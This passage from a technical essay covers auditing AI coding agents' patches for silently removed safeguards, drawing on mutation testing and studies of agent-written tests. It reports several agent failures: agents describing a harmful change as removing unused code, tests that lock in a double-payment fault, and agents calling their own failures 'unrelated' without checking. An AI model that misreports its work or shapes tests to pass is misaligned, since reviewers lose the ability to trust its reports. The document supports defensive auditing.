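| GPT-5.2 Thinking on edited lines only (Oliveira and colleagues) | 100% | 87% | 0 | 852 |

These figures are illustrative, since ordinary patches differ from the material in the studies and newer models would probably do better, but they show how much false alarms matter when removals are rare. GPT-5.2 Thinking missed nothing, but a reviewer who followed up its warnings would have to examine almost every patch. Even at GPT-5.4's rates, only about a third of warnings would be real. For half to be real, a judge that catches 90% of removals could flag at most about 1.8% of harmless patches.

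A team may reasonably accept less. If a warning takes 15 minutes to check and a third of warnings are real, each removal takes 45 minutes to find on average. That is little time to spend finding a fault that causes duplicate refunds, but a lot for one that changes a label in a report.

The same applies to misses. At the lowest non-zero rate in the table, a team that accepts 1,000 agent patches a month would still release a silent removal every month. If that is unacceptable, as it is for payments, the team needs a test for the specific safeguard. A test that repeats a key will catch the faulty refund rewrite every time, even if the judge is unreliable.

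Discarding a mutant calls for a stricter standard than flagging a patch. If a model wrongly classifies a mutant as equivalent, nobody writes the missing test, and every later patch is checked without it. Meta's detector was rarely wrong when it classified a mutant as equivalent. But without preprocessing, about one in five discarded mutants would be real faults if an audit also discarded the uncertain cases, so an audit should keep those. An audit can safely discard a mutant whose machine code matches the original's, but when a mutant disables a safeguard, a person should confirm any model's finding that behaviour is unchanged.

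## Using mutants to audit a change an agent has made

A test for a specific safeguard helps only if someone thinks to write it. Mutants can prompt an auditor to write one at several points in an audit, and the point chosen determines which lost safeguards the audit can detect.

### Four ways to use mutants

| Procedure | What serves as the mutant | When | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | The parent version with small changes | Before the agent starts | The loss of behaviour that the new tests check |
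| Treating the patch as a mutant | The patch itself | After the agent finishes | Any change in behaviour that a test can show, wanted or not |
| Predicting faults | The parent version with mistakes the task might lead to | Once the task is known | Faults similar to the predicted ones |
| Mutating the new code | The patched version with small changes | After the agent finishes | Gaps in the tests of the code that is there now |

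Hardening uses the parent version's surviving mutants as a list of missing tests. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) defines a hardening test as one that passes on the current version and would rightly fail on at least one faulty future version. A team can write such tests before knowing the agent's task and run them on every later patch. But because the tests target the mutants rather than the patch, they can miss a fault that resembles no mutant.

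An auditor can also treat the patch as a mutant of the parent version and look for a test that kills it. Such a test, which passes on the parent and fails on the patch, is a catching test. Its writer can see both versions and target the difference. For example, if the patched refund function remembers only the latest key, the writer would notice that a single key has replaced a set of keys, and could try key A, then key B, then key A again. However, this search also finds every change the task required. If it finds nothing, the patch may still behave differently from the parent on an input nobody tried.

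To predict faults, a model lists the ways an attempt at the task could go wrong, builds each one as a mutant of the parent version, and writes a test that kills it. The auditor then runs these tests on the real patch. If the task is to tidy the refund function, the list might include dropping the repeat check, remembering only one key, and comparing the amount with the whole payment instead of what remains of it. This method works even if the patch contains a different mistake, as long as the tests also detect that one.

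Mutating the new code cannot reveal behaviour the agent removed, as the refund rewrite showed. It is still useful when the agent has added code, because a surviving mutant points to an addition that no test protects. It also prepares for the next patch, which will start from the code the agent has just finished. In the chains of requests that Cuadron and Gupta studied, agents mostly broke behaviour they had added for earlier requests, and hardening the tests after each request would have targeted that behaviour.

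### The repeated-request test

Hardening the refund function produces the repeated-key test that illustrated premise 2. Written out in full, it is:

```
test_repeated_request:
    order = a new order with 100 paid
    refund(order, 30, "A") must return 30
    refund(order, 30, "A") must return 30
```

| Version | Second call returns | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Parent version | 30 | Passes |
| Mutant with the check in line 1 disabled | 60 | Fails |
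| Mutant without line 5 | 60 | Fails |
| Agent's rewrite | 60 | Fails |
| Version that remembers only the latest key | 30 | Passes |

The surviving mutants showed that no existing test protected the repeat check, and the parent version supplied the expected answer of 30, so this test could be written without guessing what the agent would do. Harman and colleagues call this use of the parent version a regression oracle. An oracle determines the correct result of a test, and a regression oracle treats the parent version's behaviour as correct.

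They also warn of a "Regression Only Trap", in which a tool produces only tests that must pass on the current version and so cannot find faults already in it. The trap matters less here than in testing generally, because a silent removal is by definition the loss of something the parent version did.

### Meta's trial of catching tests

Meta has tried three of the four procedures on patches to its large backend systems. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that runs overnight on patches that another program has flagged as risky. Language models wrote all 22,126 tests in the study.

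Meta used ACH, its existing mutant-based test generator, for hardening. To predict faults, a model inferred the purpose of each patch from its code, title and summary. As a baseline, another tool wrote tests for the parent version without targeting mutants.

| How the model wrote the tests | Tests | Tests that passed on the parent version and failed on the patch | Patches with at least one such test |
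|---|---|---|---|
| No particular target | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| Hardening with ACH | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
| Patch treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| Predicted faults | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

Most of the remaining tests were by-products of ACH, which almost never caught anything.

Predicting faults clearly did best, even though it produced the fewest tests per patch. Treating the patch as a mutant caught changes in only slightly more patches than untargeted tests, though it needed fewer tests. Becker and colleagues report that tests written with knowledge of the patch were about four times as likely to catch a change as hardening tests, but they left the untargeted tests out of that comparison, and those did better than the other hardening tests.

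The poor result for hardening does not show that the procedure is weak in general. ACH wrote only about two tests per patch, whereas an auditor would try to kill every surviving mutant in the code the agent is about to change. The experiment also ran each test against a single patch, but a hardening test stays in the suite for years. Still, a handful of hardening tests will usually miss the next bad patch.

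The workflows that predict faults or attack the patch produce hardening tests as a by-product. In one month, 7,987 of the 8,797 tests they generated passed on the patch, and a team could keep the useful ones.

### Asking whether a change was intended

The percentages in the table count changes in behaviour, and most such changes are deliberate. To find the faults among them, the researchers contacted 41 engineers between mid-September and the end of October 2025 and asked each whether a particular change was intended. Eight confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures in production. For the other four, the engineers added protective code in two cases and abandoned the patch in two. Most of the other alarms were for intended changes.

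The researchers chose these 41 cases because they looked promising, so the 20% success rate does not apply to alarms in general. When they examined 600 alarms by hand, almost all were false. Many came from faults in the tests, such as a badly built stand-in for another part of the system, or a check that items appeared in a particular order when the order did not matter.

Automatic assessors reduced this work by scoring the alarms. One applied fixed rules, and the others asked language models whether each failure looked like an unexpected fault. Discarding the alarms with the lowest scores cut human review by about 70%, and Becker and colleagues believe it lost no real faults. More than 98% of the discarded alarms were false, but Becker and colleagues point out that a method that called every alarm false would also have done well on this measure.

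There is less evidence that the assessors can pick out the real faults. They agreed with one another barely more often than they would by chance. Becker and colleagues think this means that each assessor contributes something different, and they support this by comparing patches that human reviewers accepted with patches they did not. Most of the comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction for tests that treated the patch as a mutant, but only one in six did for tests based on predicted faults. The assessors therefore seem better suited to discarding obvious false alarms than to replacing the engineer's answer.

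The way Meta put the question to its engineers probably mattered as much as the filtering. An engineer did not have to read a test. The first message described the old and new behaviour and asked whether the change was expected, and dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. For the refund function, the message might be:

> A refund of 30 sent twice with the same key used to pay 30 in total. It now pays 60. Is that expected?

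A shop owner who has never seen the code could answer this question. Judging a change in the order of items in a large data structure takes far longer, so the rule-based assessor gave higher priority to alarms that an engineer could dismiss quickly.

These results support premise 3, that people can quickly tell unwanted changes from intended ones, provided that something else filters the alarms first. If each of the 41 answers took five minutes, the engineers spent less than three and a half hours, or about 50 minutes per serious fault, not counting the researchers' work on the 600 alarms. In 2025, Harman and colleagues had suggested that engineers would tolerate a test generator's alarms only if at least 80% were real. Meta's engineers tolerated a rate of 20%, apparently because each alarm took them so little time.

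Meta's engineers were well placed to answer because they were still working on the patches. Someone who asked an agent to tidy a file may never have known that the file handled repeated requests. The refund question is easy because almost any shop would give the same answer, but when the answer depends on why a colleague added a check five years ago, the person who assigned the task may have to find that colleague.

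### Inferring the intention from text

A catching test can mean four different things, depending on whether the old behaviour was right and whether the new behaviour is. Harman and colleagues describe the four combinations, and the refund function has an example of each.

| Parent version | Patch | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | A real loss | A repeated request now pays 60 |
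| Right at the time | Right | An intended change | The shop now allows goodwill payments above the purchase price |
| Wrong | Right | A repair | The function now returns the latest refund, which the shop had wanted all along |
| Wrong | Wrong | One fault replaced by another | After a power failure, a repeated request pays 60 instead of nothing |

Test results alone cannot distinguish these four cases, because the test passes and then fails in each one. The other available evidence is what people wrote about the change.

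*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, a tool that prompts a model to write short programs that exercise the changed functions, runs them on the old and new versions, and then prompts a model to judge whether each difference fits the pull request's title, description and commit messages. One pull request to SciPy, a scientific library, was meant only to support more kinds of array, but it changed the differential entropy computed for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Testora flagged this because nothing in the description explained the new result. The developers had already merged the pull request without noticing the difference. Testora accepted another pull request that altered the last digits of a result, because its stated aim was better precision.

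Testora correctly flagged 60% of all unintended differences, and about 58% of the differences it flagged as unintended were unintended. Across hundreds of pull requests, Pradel found 30 with unintended changes, but 11 of those changes accidentally fixed a bug. Someone therefore still has to decide whether to keep each unintended change.

*Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ORION. Before any test runs, ORION uses a model to write two lists for each function that a pull request affects, one of behaviour that must stay the same and one of behaviour that should change. It then generates tests from both lists and runs them on the old and new versions of the code.

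The paper's main example comes from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos. A developer wanted it to skip broken Vimeo links in posts on Patreon, a membership site, and added a check for them. But the check could not read the special format yt-dlp used to store these links, so it rejected working ones too. ORION's list of behaviour to preserve included downloading from working links, and the test for that item passed before the change and failed after it. Testing only the new feature, with a broken link, would not have revealed the problem.

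On 154 pull requests, half of which had caused a known regression, ORION achieved an F1 of 0.61, compared with about 0.32 for Testora and 0.52 for the coding agent Claude Code. All three scores are low, since flagging every pull request would score 0.67. A trial on 1,459 recently merged pull requests was more encouraging. ORION found nine reproducible bug candidates, and the projects' maintainers confirmed eight. The trial did not measure how many regressions ORION missed.

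Agents create a further difficulty for these tools because agents often describe their own patches. Suppose the agent that tidied the refund function reports that it "removed unused key tracking". A tool that trusts this description will classify the double payment as intended. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) partly addresses this by predicting a change's purpose without looking at the changed code, since using that code would make the reasoning circular. Its evidence includes the conversation between developer and agent, the title and summary, the test plan and linked documents.

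Some of that material may still be the agent's own account. In an audit, the developer's messages deserve the most weight, because they show what someone asked for before the agent had done anything. For example, a request to tidy a function doesn't justify a change that pays customers twice.

### Audits that had a reference solution

Researchers who audit coding benchmarks can avoid much of this uncertainty because each task comes with a reference solution. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used those solutions to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

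The method has two stages. In the first, a model writes extra tests for each task, loosens any that seem to require the reference solution's exact details, and adds tests for relevant lines that no test has run yet. In the second, a model writes mutants of the reference solution that are wrong but still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the task and whether it is equivalent to the reference solution. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, a model writes another test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the tests are too strict, and a model relaxes them.

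Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (20%), and the top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One task in Django, a web framework, required a patch to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A new test with a non-text password rejected them. A mutant of the reference solution with the conversion deleted would survive the original test, so a tester could find the same gap that way.

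Asking a model for more tests exposed at least one wrong patch in each of 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised the number of tasks to 198, and using mutants raised it to 251. The mutants added many more tasks than coverage did, though fewer than the first batch of new tests.

Yu and colleagues inspected every task by hand and found 53 in which the new tests unfairly required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the count to 1,683, or 15%.

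Yao and colleagues instead examined each patch individually. Their system, TestJack, works as follows:

1. An agent sets up three copies of the project: one with the patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither.
2. It turns the task description into a checklist and notes which items the existing tests cover.
3. It looks for weaknesses in the patch, such as branches that no test runs. Mutation testing helps it find behaviour that the tests leave unprotected.
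4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution.
5. A second agent reads each test against the task description and rejects any that demand something the task did not require.

A patch counts as refuted if it fails at least one test that survives the last step. TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches, with a rate of 8% on SWE-bench Verified and 44% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tests written from scratch to avoid weak ones. The 8% is well below the 20% that Yu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, but the patches TestJack checked came from a newer model, so the difference may not be due to the method.

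One refuted patch was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record the image files that belong to each album. The agent added a field for them to the program but not the matching column in the database. The only test in the benchmark's evaluation checked whether the program could find an image in a folder, so the patch passed. But several of the project's older tests, which save and load data and which the benchmark did not run, failed with an error about the missing column. Anyone auditing a patch should therefore run the whole existing test suite before making any mutants.

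Yao and colleagues also compared the two approaches on three benchmarks. The tests that SWE-ABS wrote in advance caught only 10% of the patches that TestJack refuted. As in Meta's trial, tests aimed at a specific change found more than tests written without reference to it. TestJack refuted only half of the patches that SWE-ABS rejected, which suggests that some of SWE-ABS's rejections were mistaken, although TestJack may also have missed some faults.

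The studies are useful mainly as trials of the procedures, because their refutation rates don't estimate how often silent removal happens. The trials had unusually good conditions, since a reference solution was available. If a new test fails on the reference solution, the test is probably wrong, and the system can discard it without asking anyone.

### Replacing the reference solution

Yu and colleagues list their dependence on a reference solution, which ordinary work does not have, as a limitation. One possible replacement is agreement among several independent solutions. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) used such agreement in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* to audit the hidden tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site. They gave five coding agents the problem statements and one correct solution to each problem, but not the official tests or the submissions they were checking.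 The agents built sets of up to 50 difficult inputs per problem. The expected output for each input was the one that eight accepted human solutions agreed on.

Codex, one of the five agents, exposed 589 faulty programs among 20,375 that the official tests had accepted, and all five together exposed 906. Each agent's tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2% of the programs that the official tests had rejected for faulty logic, while the official tests caught 93.6% when rerun under the same conditions. Random inputs did much worse.

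These agents never saw the programs they were testing, so tests written in advance can work very well. Contest problems suit this approach because they are small and the problem statement gives every requirement, but an implicit specification is by definition missing from such a statement.

Agreement also has to come from solutions that do not share the same mistakes. Codex's tests initially produced 729 reproducible failures. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 of them because a larger group of accepted solutions agreed with the program under test. Nearly all of these came from one problem on which the original eight solutions were wrong. In a separate experiment, they compared the expected outputs with the answers of programs written by language models. In 15 of 1,795 cases, a wrong answer was more common among these programs than the correct one. A team could ask several agents to do the same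 task and compare the results, but if every agent removes the repeat check as clutter, the results will match even though they all pay twice.

Contests also have rules about which inputs are legal, and Xie and colleagues discarded failures that occurred only on illegal inputs. Most software has no such rules. For example, the owner and the support staff would disagree about whether −30 is a legal refund, because the support staff use it to correct mistakes.

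When a change may have silently removed behaviour, the parent version is usually a better replacement than a vote because it already contains that behaviour. How far an auditor can rely on the parent version depends on the task.

| Task | What the parent version can settle |
|---|---|
| Restructure code, or delete code that nothing uses | Every result, since none should change |
| Add a feature | The results of everything people could already do |
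| Fix a bug | Results that the bug did not affect |
| Change a rule | Results outside the rule, once someone has decided where the rule ends |

Meta's rule-based assessor reflects the first two rows. It treats any specific change in behaviour as suspicious if the patch was meant to restructure code, remove dead code or only add something. For such tasks, an audit can be almost entirely automatic, because a catching test that works reliably is probably evidence of a fault.

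When a task changes a rule, such as the refund limit, the auditor has to remove the tests for the old rule. Any other test failure is still a warning, even in the function the patch was supposed to change.

A bug fix can also remove a protection without failing the test for it, if that test checks the wrong result. Suppose the task is to make the refund function return the latest refund instead of the running total. An agent does this but also removes the protection against repeated requests. Both calls in the repeated-request test now return 30, so the test passes, although the shop has paid out 60. The test would fail if it also checked the total recorded in the order. A hardening test stays useful for longer when it checks the effect people rely on, such as this total, even if checking the returned value is enough to kill the current mutants.

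## Whether tests written by agents protect the intended behaviour

The repeated-request test checked for 30 because the parent version returned 30. If someone had written the test by running the agent's rewrite and using its output as the expected value, it would have checked for 60. Premise 4, that tests reflect what people want and not merely what the code does, is therefore in doubt when agents write tests along with their code.

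### The oracle problem

It is usually easy to find inputs for a test and hard to know what the output should be, which testers call the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles. They suggest asking what someone would point to to defend a verdict, and distinguish seven possible sources. These sources lead to different answers for the second of two refunds of 30 with the same key.

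| Source of the expected answer | Expected total after the second request |
|---|---|
| The current code, after the agent's rewrite | 60 |
| An earlier version of the code | 30 |
| A written specification | No answer, since no document mentions repeated keys |
| A separately written program | Depends on whether its author thought of repeated requests |
| A person, such as the shop's owner | 30 |
| A model's general knowledge | Probably 30, as in most payment systems |
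| Signs of failure, such as a crash | No answer, since neither version crashes |

A test oracle derived from the current code will detect later changes, but it treats any existing fault as correct behaviour. In just over half of the studies, the oracle used no specification. Such oracles work on undocumented code, but when someone disputes a failure, there is little to check it against.

People can also disagree about the right answer, as with the refund of −30. Harman and colleagues point out that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's.

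### Strength and correctness

A test suite is strong if it fails when behaviour changes, and correct if it requires the right behaviour. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list without altering the original. A test that checks only the returned list is correct but weak, because it would still pass if the function scrambled the original. If the code wrongly sorts the original list, a test based on the code may require the original to be sorted. A test can also require too much, such as a particular order for equal items when nobody asked for one.

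Mutation score measures only strength. Suppose the agent adds this test after its rewrite of the refund function:

```
test_two_refunds:
    order = a new order with 100 paid
    refund(order, 50, "A") must return 50
    refund(order, 50, "A") must return 100
```

The new test passes only if a repeated refund request pays out twice, yet adding it raises the mutation score from 60% to 80%. The original two tests kill three of the five mutants that a tool can make from the rewritten code. In one of the two survivors, line 3 rejects a refund equal to the unrefunded part of the payment. The new test kills that mutant because the second refund of 50 raises an error.

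A correct test would assert 50 both times. That test fails on the rewrite, so a mutation tool can't use it, because the tool needs tests that pass on the code it mutates. A team that judged tests by their mutation score on the new code would therefore keep the wrong test and discard the correct one. If someone later restored the protection, the wrong test would fail and the repair would look like a bug.

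Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted small faults in code from 145 merged pull requests to three Python projects, and kept only those that the project's tests missed but some other test could detect. They gave a language model the code from before each pull request and the faulty code from after it. The model wrote tests for the changed lines and revised them until they passed or it ran out of attempts.

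Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it, and an ordinary test generator would have discarded those because the model had failed to make them pass. Most of the other tests gave the same result on both versions.

After several later pull requests, 83% to 91% of the wrong tests still protected the same fault. When Charoosaei and colleagues put faults from many pull requests into one program, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of those faults.

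These rates assume that nobody reads the generated tests, and the faults were mutants, not real mistakes by agents. A silent removal should also be easier to recognise, because the parent version of the refund function plainly shows the correct behaviour. Many of the planted faults were in code that the pull request had just changed, where the older version may not show it.

### Tests written from a requirement

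An agent given a written requirement can base its tests on that requirement instead of the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), researchers took ten real bugs in a Java library, wrote requirements describing the intended behaviour, and had five models write test oracles. The oracles agreed more with the requirements than with the code under test. This supports the idea that agents can use written requirements this way, but ten bugs is a small sample, and the models may have seen this well-known library in training.

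*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and harder trial, with 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. For each task, four coding agents each received a written requirement, the project and an implementation of the requirement. They had to write checks that would reject code that broke the requirement and accept code that met it, along with inputs to run the checks on. The acceptable code included alternative versions that differed only in ways the requirement left open.

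The agents' checks judged every version correctly in 45% to 63% of tasks. They missed the faulty version in 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected acceptable code in 15% to 27%. When the researchers supplied inputs known to expose the faults that Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had missed, the checks still missed about three quarters of them, so better inputs alone would not have been enough.

In the main trial, the agents saw a correct implementation. Zhong and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks with the faulty version instead. In both trials, they instructed the agents to follow the requirement but did not tell them whether the code met it.

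| Model | All versions judged correctly, correct code shown | All versions judged correctly, faulty code shown | Correct code rejected, correct code shown | Correct code rejected, faulty code shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 46% | 4% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 21% | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% | 0% | 12% |

The agents reacted differently when the faulty code failed their own checks. Opus and GLM nearly always decided that the checks were wrong, and the share of faults detected fell from 66% to 33% for Opus and from 75% to 44% for GLM. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek decided that the code was wrong and kept detecting most of the faults, but their checks also enforced conditions that were not in the requirement. An agent that tests its own refund rewrite is at a greater disadvantage than any of them, because there is no written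 requirement about repeated keys to check the code against.

When an agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misreading can make both wrong. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents received written requirements but never saw the hidden tests or their results. They finished 74% of stages with their own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

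The agents' own tests gave almost no indication of whether the code was correct. The hidden test results from the previous stage were a much better guide. When an agent's own tests passed, the hidden tests also passed in 71% of cases if the code from the previous stage had passed its hidden tests, and in 24.5% if it had not.

Incomplete testing explains only part of this. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code and its tests exercised every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Faulty logic or a misread requirement caused more than half of these failures. The researchers checked the first failed expectation in a sample of 60. A specification stated that expectation outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12. In the other 14, the expectation followed only from the existing project, so these cases come closest to implicit specifications.

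Agents were also poor judges of their own failing tests. They ended 367 stages with a failure and called it unrelated or already present in 321 of them, but they had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. In an audit, anyone can check such a claim by running the test on the starting code.

### How many faults agents' tests detect

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures the correctness and strength of tests separately. Agents had to write a complete test suite for each of 165 open-source command-line applications, using a detailed specification but without seeing the program. The share of tests that pass on the real program indicates correctness, and the share of mutants that those passing tests kill indicates strength.

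Each application has 74 mutants on average. To make each mutant, an agent started with one requirement and a reference test for it, then changed the program to break that requirement with as few side effects as possible. Rule-based mutants, by contrast, may break several requirements, crash the program or do nothing. For 73% of the agent's mutants, exactly one reference test detects the change. The reference suite kills all of them, so none is equivalent to the original program and a perfect score is possible.

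The agents also wrote implementations from the same specifications, which the researchers ran against the reference tests.

| Model | Mutants killed | Own tests that pass on the real program | Reference tests that its own implementation passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
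| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The stronger agents implemented most of the requirements but left many untested. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep has to accept several files at once, and one mutant ignores the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one file and missed the change, while Opus tested with two and detected it. Another mutant prints a setup script for the wrong shell. Opus's test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so the test still passed.

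Sol wrote about a fifth as many tests as the reference suites contain. Letting it run the real program made more of its tests valid but raised its kill rate only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The quality of the specification mattered much more. On 30 applications, replacing the detailed specification with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's kill rate from 25.5% to 4.0%. This suggests that agents' tests may miss implicit specifications, which by definition are not in the documentation, although an audit can also give the agent the parent version's source code.

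A score of 55.5% is not comparable with an ordinary mutation score. These mutants are so narrow that a single missing test can leave one alive, whereas many ordinary mutants crash and are therefore easy to kill. Egashira and colleagues also did not measure how many of these mutants people would kill with tests written from the same documents. Repeatedly returning surviving mutants to the agent might raise the scores, but it would use more compute.

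In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) used a much cruder mutation. For 90 test-writing tasks, they replaced the code under test with a stub that does nothing and required the agent's tests to fail. A judge model also checked that the tests covered the cases the task called for. The best agent succeeded in 44% of attempts. Agents' tests missed required cases more often than they passed on the stub.

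One task concerned a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document manager. GPT-5.4 tested it on two messages that had already been read, checking that the function returned 0, made no changes and left both messages in the mailbox. This test would still pass if the function's whole body were replaced by `return 0`. The reference tests used cases that require the function to act, for example by marking messages as read or deleting them.

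Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents usually test what a function should do and rarely test what it should not do or should leave unchanged. A test of protection against repeated requests is of the rarer kind, because it has to check that a second payment does not happen.

The form of an assertion is a poor guide to such problems. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) sorted 86,156 changes to test files in agents' pull requests by the kind of assertion they added, a method that would count the test that requires double payment as strong. It rated 80.2% of the changes as weak or lacking any explicit check, but much of that share is an artefact, because an edit to an existing file may need no new assertion. In newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The agents date from December 2024 to July 2025,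 so these rates are out of date.

### A comparison with people's tests

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Leith had built Extractor, a tool for analysing compiled Apple programs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 over several weeks. Claude mostly decided when to write tests. Leith used four methods to compare samples of these tests with samples from Django and pandas, two large projects with human-written tests.

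| Method | Measure | Extractor | Django | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the code change that came with the test | Tests that then fail | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutate the code that the change touched | Mutants killed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutate the code that the test runs | Mutants killed | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Have AI agents grade the test's design on seven points | Tests with a critical flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

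Claude's tests were about as strong as people's on the first three methods, and critical flaws were rare everywhere. Two other projects with tests by recent Claude models gave similar results. Older models did worse. In Quay, a system for storing software packages, 10.3% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessors had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% of those by later models.

Model age may explain some of the older, more negative findings, but not those of TestSuiteBench and SpecGuardBench, which tested the newer Claude Opus 5. Findings differ partly because the studies compare agents' tests with different standards. In Leith's study, people's tests also miss about half of the mutants, whereas the TestSuiteBench reference suite kills every mutant by construction.

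The tasks also differed. Extractor's tests were written alongside the program, and in 37% of the sessions where Claude wrote tests, it was fixing a bug that had already revealed what to check. TestSuiteBench requires a whole suite at once, without access to the program, and penalises every omission. Leith mainly scored existing tests. Omissions are not the whole explanation, though, because Leith also ran Extractor's full suite and part of Django's against 679 mutants each, and they killed 58.8% and 58.3% respectively.

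The main reason for premise 4 is that Leith's methods hardly measure correctness. The test that requires double payment would pass the first method, since it succeeds on the agent's rewrite and fails on the parent version. The design review checks whether a test does what its name or description claims, but an agent that mistakes double payment for the intended behaviour would write a description that matches the test. Leith's results are good evidence that Claude's Python tests are as strong as people's, but they don't show that the tests check for the right behaviour.

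### Expectations that move with the fault

The double-payment test contains a fixed wrong number. A test can also calculate its expected answer from the code it is judging, and then it may be unable to fail at all. Suppose the repeated-request test ends like this:

```
    refund(order, 30, "A") must return order.refunded
```

On the parent version, the second call returns 30 and the order records 30. On the agent's rewrite, both numbers are 60, so the test still passes.

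In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) found this problem in the tests of an air traffic control simulator. A coding agent directed by Canedo had written both the tests and the code they checked. One test concerned holding patterns, the racetrack-shaped loops that waiting aircraft fly. The pattern should be twice as wide as the aircraft's turning radius, and the test allowed a 6% error. But the test calculated the radius with the simulator's own function and the simulated aircraft's actual speed.

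A mutant that lowers the speed from 230 to 200 knots makes the pattern 24% narrower. The expected width shrinks by 24% too, so the test passes. If m is the measured width, e the expected width and k the factor by which a fault changes both, then

km / ke = m / e

and the comparison comes out the same whatever k is. More test inputs would not help.

Canedo tested the effect in both directions. One experiment replaced the simulator's values with ones from published flight rules. Before the replacement, example-based tests killed 35 of the module's 46 mutants, but the property tests, which check general rules on many generated inputs, killed only 12. After it, the property tests killed 21, with no new assertions. Eight of the nine extra kills came from no longer using the aircraft's actual speed. The same three tests killed all eight, so these kills reflect the same symptom.

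In another experiment, Canedo weakened a sound property test. The simulator keeps a signal on through brief interruptions, and the test had added up the length of each interruption independently. Canedo changed it to read the simulator's own timer, which a reviewer might welcome because it removes duplicate work. The property tests for that code then killed 14 of 19 mutants, down from 18.

The evidence comes from one person's work on one system, and the problem often did no harm. Canedo corrected six cases, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 mutants recovered. The problem does harm mainly when the borrowed value determines the size of the expected result.

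Mutants expose the weakness of the test that compares the answer with `order.refunded`. Deleting line 5 of the refund function produces a mutant that this test does not kill, and an auditor who reads the list of survivors will see it. No mutant exposes a test that expects a fixed wrong number, because that test readily fails when the code changes and so kills mutants.

### How far premise 4 holds

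Premise 4 is false as a general claim about tests that agents write. Even with a written requirement, the best agents in SpecGuardBench judged every version correctly in fewer than two thirds of tasks, and results were worse when the code they were given was faulty. A high mutation score does not make up for this.

To catch a silent removal, a test only needs to record what the parent version did, so when the test is written matters more than who writes it.

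Tests recorded from the parent version also preserve its faults, so they will fail when someone fixes those faults. That false alarm may take only a few minutes to dismiss, whereas a test recorded after the rewrite makes the double payment look like a requirement.

When an agent submits tests with its patch, the auditor should also run them on the parent version. A test that fails on the parent version and passes on the patched one shows a change in behaviour. This is normal for a new feature, but tidying code should produce no such test. The double-payment test fails on the parent version, where the second call returns 50, so this check would expose it without any mutants. The check can't detect lost behaviour that none of the agent's tests exercise, so the auditor still needs the parent version's surviving mutants.

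For safeguards that matter as much as payments, someone who knows the business should also confirm the expected values. Only a person can settle whether the shop wants the running total or the latest refund, and the question can be as short as the ones Meta sent its engineers.

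## Agents that work to the tests instead of the requirement

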